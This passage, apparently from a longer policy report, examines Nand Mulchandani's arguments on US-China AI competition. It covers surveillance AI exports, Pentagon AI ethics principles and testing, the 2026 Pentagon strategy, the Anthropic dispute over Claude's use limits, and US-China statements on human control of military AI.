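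They also found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technology. For the United States, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. This result and Greitens's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. China's deals were split almost evenly between the two groups of countries, but autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer and buy less advanced technology in general, so they bought more surveillance AI than their other purchases would suggest.

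Most worryingly, autocracies and weak democracies were roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was unusually high (one standard deviation above normal). The lower figure is only weakly statistically significant. The economists found no such pattern for American surveillance AI, or for mature democracies buying from China.

It is much less clear that the imports made these countries more authoritarian. Of the 21 that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. These numbers are small, and a government that is cracking down will probably both buy cameras and rig elections. Beraja and colleagues make this point themselves. They also found that elections got worse in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest,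 although that estimate is noisier.

The data come largely from public announcements, so they may leave out sales to dictators that American companies kept quiet about, though at least one company did announce a deal with Kuwait. The economists knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had adopted some kind of ban on sales, but the pattern was similar before the first of these bans, in 2018.

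These figures support Mulchandani's claim that the United States could build this kind of technology, since American companies were already selling it to 57 countries. But they make it harder to present surveillance AI as something Americans had decided not to pursue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy* suggests paying less attention to which country a system comes from and more to how and why people use it. By that standard the United States still looks better than China, because its companies sold mostly to democracies.

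### Does surveillance make a country better at AI?

Mulchandani treated surveillance as a separate contest that the United States could choose not to enter. Several of the same economists have found evidence that it is connected to the broader AI competition.

For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected data on 9,267 instances of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After local unrest, governments bought more facial recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more for both commercial and government customers, according to the 2021 version of the paper.

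The likely reason is that a company that works for the police may get access to video from street cameras, which it can use to train its software. Once the software recognizes faces well, the company can sell a version to a shop that wants customers to pay by showing their faces. The 2025 export paper adds that companies with public security contracts became more likely to sell abroad.

Beraja and colleagues argue that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other on two conditions: the technology has to help the ruler stay in power, and the ruler's demand for it has to lead to innovation in other uses too. Mulchandani's argument needs the second condition to fail, because then the United States would lose nothing important by staying out of surveillance work. If that work also makes companies better at commercial AI, staying out puts the United States at a disadvantage, and surveillance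 work in effect subsidizes industry in the country with fewer scruples.

This also challenges the old and comforting idea, described in CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, that autocracies would have to become more democratic to keep up technologically. Data was supposed to be one reason this would no longer be true, because an autocracy can collect so much of it.

The harm to the United States is probably smaller than this suggests. The studies are about facial recognition companies, and they don't show that police contracts improved China's military AI. Software trained on Chinese street video may not work well elsewhere, as Mulchandani said of data on Chinese citizens generally. The Chinese government also gave AI companies generous subsidies and helped them recruit, so surveillance contracts are only part of the reason for their success. Facial recognition was a much bigger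 part of the AI industry in the 2010s than it is now. Today's leading models learn mostly from text and code, so surveillance video is not much help in training them.

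## Did he think ethics rules would slow the United States down?

No. Mulchandani wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, and he thought testing and ethical rules would help, because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

In July 2020, The Washington Times quoted him as saying "we can't afford to slow down." At the same briefing, he criticized China and Russia for developing autonomous combat systems without adequate safeguards. These remarks are in tension because safeguards take time, which gives a country in a hurry a reason to skip them. He doesn't seem to have addressed this conflict that day, so his answer comes mostly from his remarks in September and October.

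### Why he thought testing would help

Mulchandani told the Politico conference in October that AI was "brittle and very early-stage technology", according to MeriTalk. A brittle system works well in familiar conditions and can fail suddenly in unfamiliar ones. He pointed out that the AI in wide use at the time mostly recommended things to buy or watch. Errors in those recommendations do little harm, but bad advice about where to aim artillery can kill your own troops.

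He gave the need for trust as one reason the military hadn't taken AI further, and called explainability, testing, trust and ethics "highly connected pieces". He didn't explain the connection, but the reasoning is probably that officers who know AI is brittle are rightly wary of it and won't use tools they don't trust. Testing shows them where a tool works, explanations let them check a particular answer, and ethical rules establish who is responsible if something goes wrong. Without these, the Pentagon would deliver tools quickly, but officers wouldn't use them.

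Whether testing saves time overall depends on how long it takes and how many failures it prevents. For example, an untested tool might reach the troops in 12 months but have a 50 percent chance of failing in use and needing another 12 months of repairs. The troops would then wait an average of 18 months for a working tool. If three months of testing cut the chance of failure to 10 percent, the average wait would fall to about 16 months. If the same testing took six months, the average would rise to about 19, and a rival that skipped testing would have a working tool sooner on average.

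Mulchandani also thought that most of the delay came from deploying commercial technology on existing military systems, which the military wasn't going to throw away. Rivers (2020), in *JAIC’s Nand Mulchandani on Global AI Partnerships, Ethical Framework Dev’t*, quotes him as calling this "the real tricky part". If he was right, dropping the ethics rules would have saved the Pentagon little time.

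### The rules in 2020

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, as Lopez (2020) reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Heather Roff, their main author, said in WBUR's March 2026 radio discussion *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that the work began in 2018 with a series of expert meetings. She said the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, then presented the principles to Defense Secretary Mark Esper, who approved them.

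| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they build and use |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design |
| Reliable | Each system has a defined use, and testers check that it is safe and effective for that use |
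| Governable | People can switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend |

Roff said "equitable" was about mathematical bias, which can turn up in anything from pay raises to combat operations. The military may want a system that favors certain patterns in the data, but it should know which ones.

The JAIC was responsible for training the armed services in the principles and putting them into practice, VentureBeat reported. The Pentagon also had Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

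The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. Roff pointed out that militaries already have missiles that recognize their own targets. With those weapons, people exercise judgment earlier, when they choose the target, plan the attack and estimate the harm to civilians.

Mulchandani said in July that none of the JAIC's products "right now" were going to be autonomous weapons, and that its first lethal project would be under full human control. In October, he said of modern commercial AI that "we actually don't have any of them deployed" on weapons. Neither assurance means that the American military had no weapons with autonomous functions, and by saying "right now" he left open what the JAIC might build later.

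### The AI Partnership for Defense

The JAIC launched the AI Partnership for Defense the week after Mulchandani's September briefing, where he told reporters that it "embodies American leadership in AI", according to the Department of Defense. By October, he said, 13 countries were working together on shared principles because "we actually do need to build a lot of confidence in this". The group included Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel as well as European countries, although Rivers describes it as NATO and other European allies.

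He seems to have hoped the principles would bring a practical advantage. Countries that agree on how to test AI and who is responsible for it should be more willing to share data and use one another's systems. Shared data would help American AI work in more places. China would find this hard to copy because it has fewer close military partners.

That gives a country a selfish reason to adopt ethical rules, even if its officials have little interest in ethics. But agreeing on principles is easier than exchanging data or building things together, and the partnership would make the United States faster only if its members went on to do one of those. Talks among 13 governments are also usually slow.

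### What he meant by speed

When Mulchandani talked about speed, he mostly meant adopting and updating software quickly. In *Software-Defined Warfare*, he and Shanahan argued that the Pentagon needed to redesign its systems so that it could change them easily and cheaply. CSIS predicted in its announcement of the paper's launch that the side that adapted faster, including by updating its AI models in the field, would probably gain "a significant competitive advantage".

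The paper's recommendations are mostly about engineering. According to Defense One (2022), Mulchandani and Shanahan suggested removing single points of failure, where one broken part can stop a whole system, giving older systems standard interfaces so that other programs could use them, and delivering software just in time. They also suggested building autonomy into "endpoint systems", the devices at the edge of a network. A drone with some autonomy can keep working when the enemy jams its connection, but the person who is supposed to control it may be unable to reach it. This recommendation therefore needs rules like Directive 3000.09 more than the others do.

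This kind of speed can make AI safer. If testers find that a model mistakes ambulances for trucks, a military that updates its software every week can fix the problem in days, while one that updates every two years may have to keep using the flawed model until the next update. But frequent updates also require frequent testing, because a new version can break something that used to work. Most software companies automate many of their tests, but weapons tests are harder to automate.

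By May 2024, Mulchandani was making a similar argument about generative AI. He told the Associated Press' *Insider Q&A* that month that the CIA was "all in 100%" on it and had beaten an advisory group's two-year timeline for getting past pilot projects "by a big margin". He also stood by his advice to treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". He said that when it makes things up, it can push you to think about a problem differently, but he wouldn't yet use it for precise math or to design an airplane.

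Mulchandani reconciled ethics rules with speed by choosing where to use AI. The CIA mainly used it to summarize public information, which was too much for its analysts to read in full. The analysts then looked into the details, and had to be able to explain their data and how they reached their conclusions. Mulchandani called this a "co-pilot model" in which "the human analyst has primacy". The CIA's success with this approach doesn't prove that it would work in combat, because a soldier under fire may not have time to check the AI's output the way an analyst can check a doubtful summary against the original.

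### What critics said, and Groen's reply

MITRE's *How Can Ethics Make Better AI Products* (2021) challenges the idea that speed and ethics go together. It lists the race against China among the pressures that lead people to deploy AI without enough evaluation. Moving faster leaves less time to test a system and act on the results, so decisions to act quickly and to act responsibly "live in tension". MITRE agrees with Mulchandani that ethics makes for better products, but is less willing to assume that better products arrive sooner.

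Others doubted that the Pentagon took ethics seriously. Nextgov's *White House's Race to Maintain AI Dominance Misses Opportunity* (2019) said the Pentagon's AI strategy "merely tips a hat" to ethics while making speed and agility its central focus. The five principles, adopted a year later, partly answer that criticism. But Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, acknowledged that they were hard to enforce. According to ExecutiveGov, she said that ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and that her team had to turn them into something measurable for each product. For software that condenses chat messages, "reliable" might mean missing no more than one urgent message in a thousand, but "responsible" is much harder to quantify.

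A broader complaint is that talk of a race makes people cut corners. If each side believes the other is skipping safety tests, each has a reason to skip its own, even if both would prefer to be careful. In a 2019 article republished by the Carnegie Endowment, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang also worried that an arms race leaves out cooperation, and they wanted the United States and China to lead joint work on AI for problems such as pandemics and disaster response. Mulchandani's criticism of Chinese and Russian safeguards could have fed the fear that the other side was skipping tests, although he used it to argue for American restraint.

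In March 2021 Groen rejected the suggestion that the rules were slowing the United States down. He argued that trust in AI comes from "an ethical baseline" and from testing, and that commanders won't use AI they don't trust, according to Defense One. It noted that the Pentagon's guidelines were stricter than those of many companies and than anything the Chinese military had published. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE added that care also matters for security, because an enemy can tamper with training data or exploit a model's biases.

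Groen's reply works best for reliability and traceability, which users want anyway, and less well for ethical limits they don't want. China's police may trust a face recognition system completely because it has passed every test, and they can still use it to find dissidents. Commanders can also trust a system too much, especially if it has been right the last hundred times. So the need for trust gives a military a reason to test its AI, but not much reason to give up AI that works.

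### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means getting AI to do what people intend.

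Parts of the strategy resembled *Software-Defined Warfare*. Hegseth wanted small teams, quick feedback from users and systems with replaceable parts. He also told the department to arrange with its suppliers to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which would have been hard to imagine in the Pentagon that Mulchandani complained about.

The biggest difference is over testing. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" that the department had to eliminate when they delayed experiments and deployment. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that don't come from statute. That might include parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, although Hegseth didn't mention the directive. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he redefined responsible AI. He wanted models without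 "ideological 'tuning'" or suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses.

In the memo, Hegseth didn't repeal or mention the five principles. Roff said in March that people in the Pentagon were still discussing responsible AI, and that "equitable" may simply have become a hot-button word. But she said it was hard to deploy prototypes faster while doing everything possible to make sure the equipment was good.

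Mulchandani's argument about trust has some support from people who work on the problem now. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". He listed auditability and human accountability among the things AI needs on the battlefield. If Estes is right, removing tests may get AI to the troops sooner, but they may still not rely on it.

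### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy soon led to a fight with Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put advanced AI models on the government's classified networks. Its terms banned using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth demanded on February 24 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

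The case for the Pentagon is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a supplier shouldn't add its own rules. The law already restricts military surveillance of Americans. Some military analysts argue that China will build autonomous weapons and that the United States shouldn't rule them out. Commanders also need to know that a tool will be available during a war. Steven Levy of WIRED told WBUR that the quarrel may have started with reports that Anthropic had objected to the use of Claude in the American raid on Venezuela, which the company denies.

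Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported military AI in general, but said today's systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He also worried about who would oversee an army of drones without human soldiers. He argued that surveillance law was out of date, because the government may legally record conversations in public places and AI could now transcribe them all and work out who belongs to the opposition.

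Roff criticized both sides. She called the argument that China will do it anyway a "red herring" (the transcript attributes this to the host, apparently by mistake) and said it amounted to wanting to be responsible "but not when it's hard". She also thought Anthropic had not made clear where a semi-autonomous weapon becomes fully autonomous. She said no military has a weapon that decides by itself to go to war, if that was what the company meant.

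Amodei's point about reliability is close to what Mulchandani said about brittle AI, and the Pentagon's confidence in existing law is close to what Mulchandani said about the Constitution in July 2020. The dispute between Amodei and the Pentagon showed that the refusals Mulchandani had thought were mostly over could still happen.

The courts have split. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and called the Pentagon's designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order let the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic more widely, such as by telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon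 in a separate case, holding that a 2018 procurement law allowed the department to exclude Claude from its systems.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

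### The November 2026 statements

Mulchandani contrasted a careful United States with a China that lacked safeguards. In November 2026, the two governments at least sounded alike on human control of AI. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

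This doesn't prove that China has adopted safeguards like the ones Mulchandani described. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's wording also leaves room for strikes that no human approves. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish may not be part of a "major military operation". A general who launches a thousand drones is "involved" even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

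Bessent's statement is slightly at odds with the Anthropic dispute, in which the Pentagon had punished a company for refusing to allow autonomous warfare. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting the limit. Even so, it is harder now than in 2020 to argue that the United States has the stricter rules.

The governments have made more definite plans for dealing with accidents. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The channel could help stop a malfunction from turning into a war, but it wouldn't let either side check whether a person had approved the other's attack.
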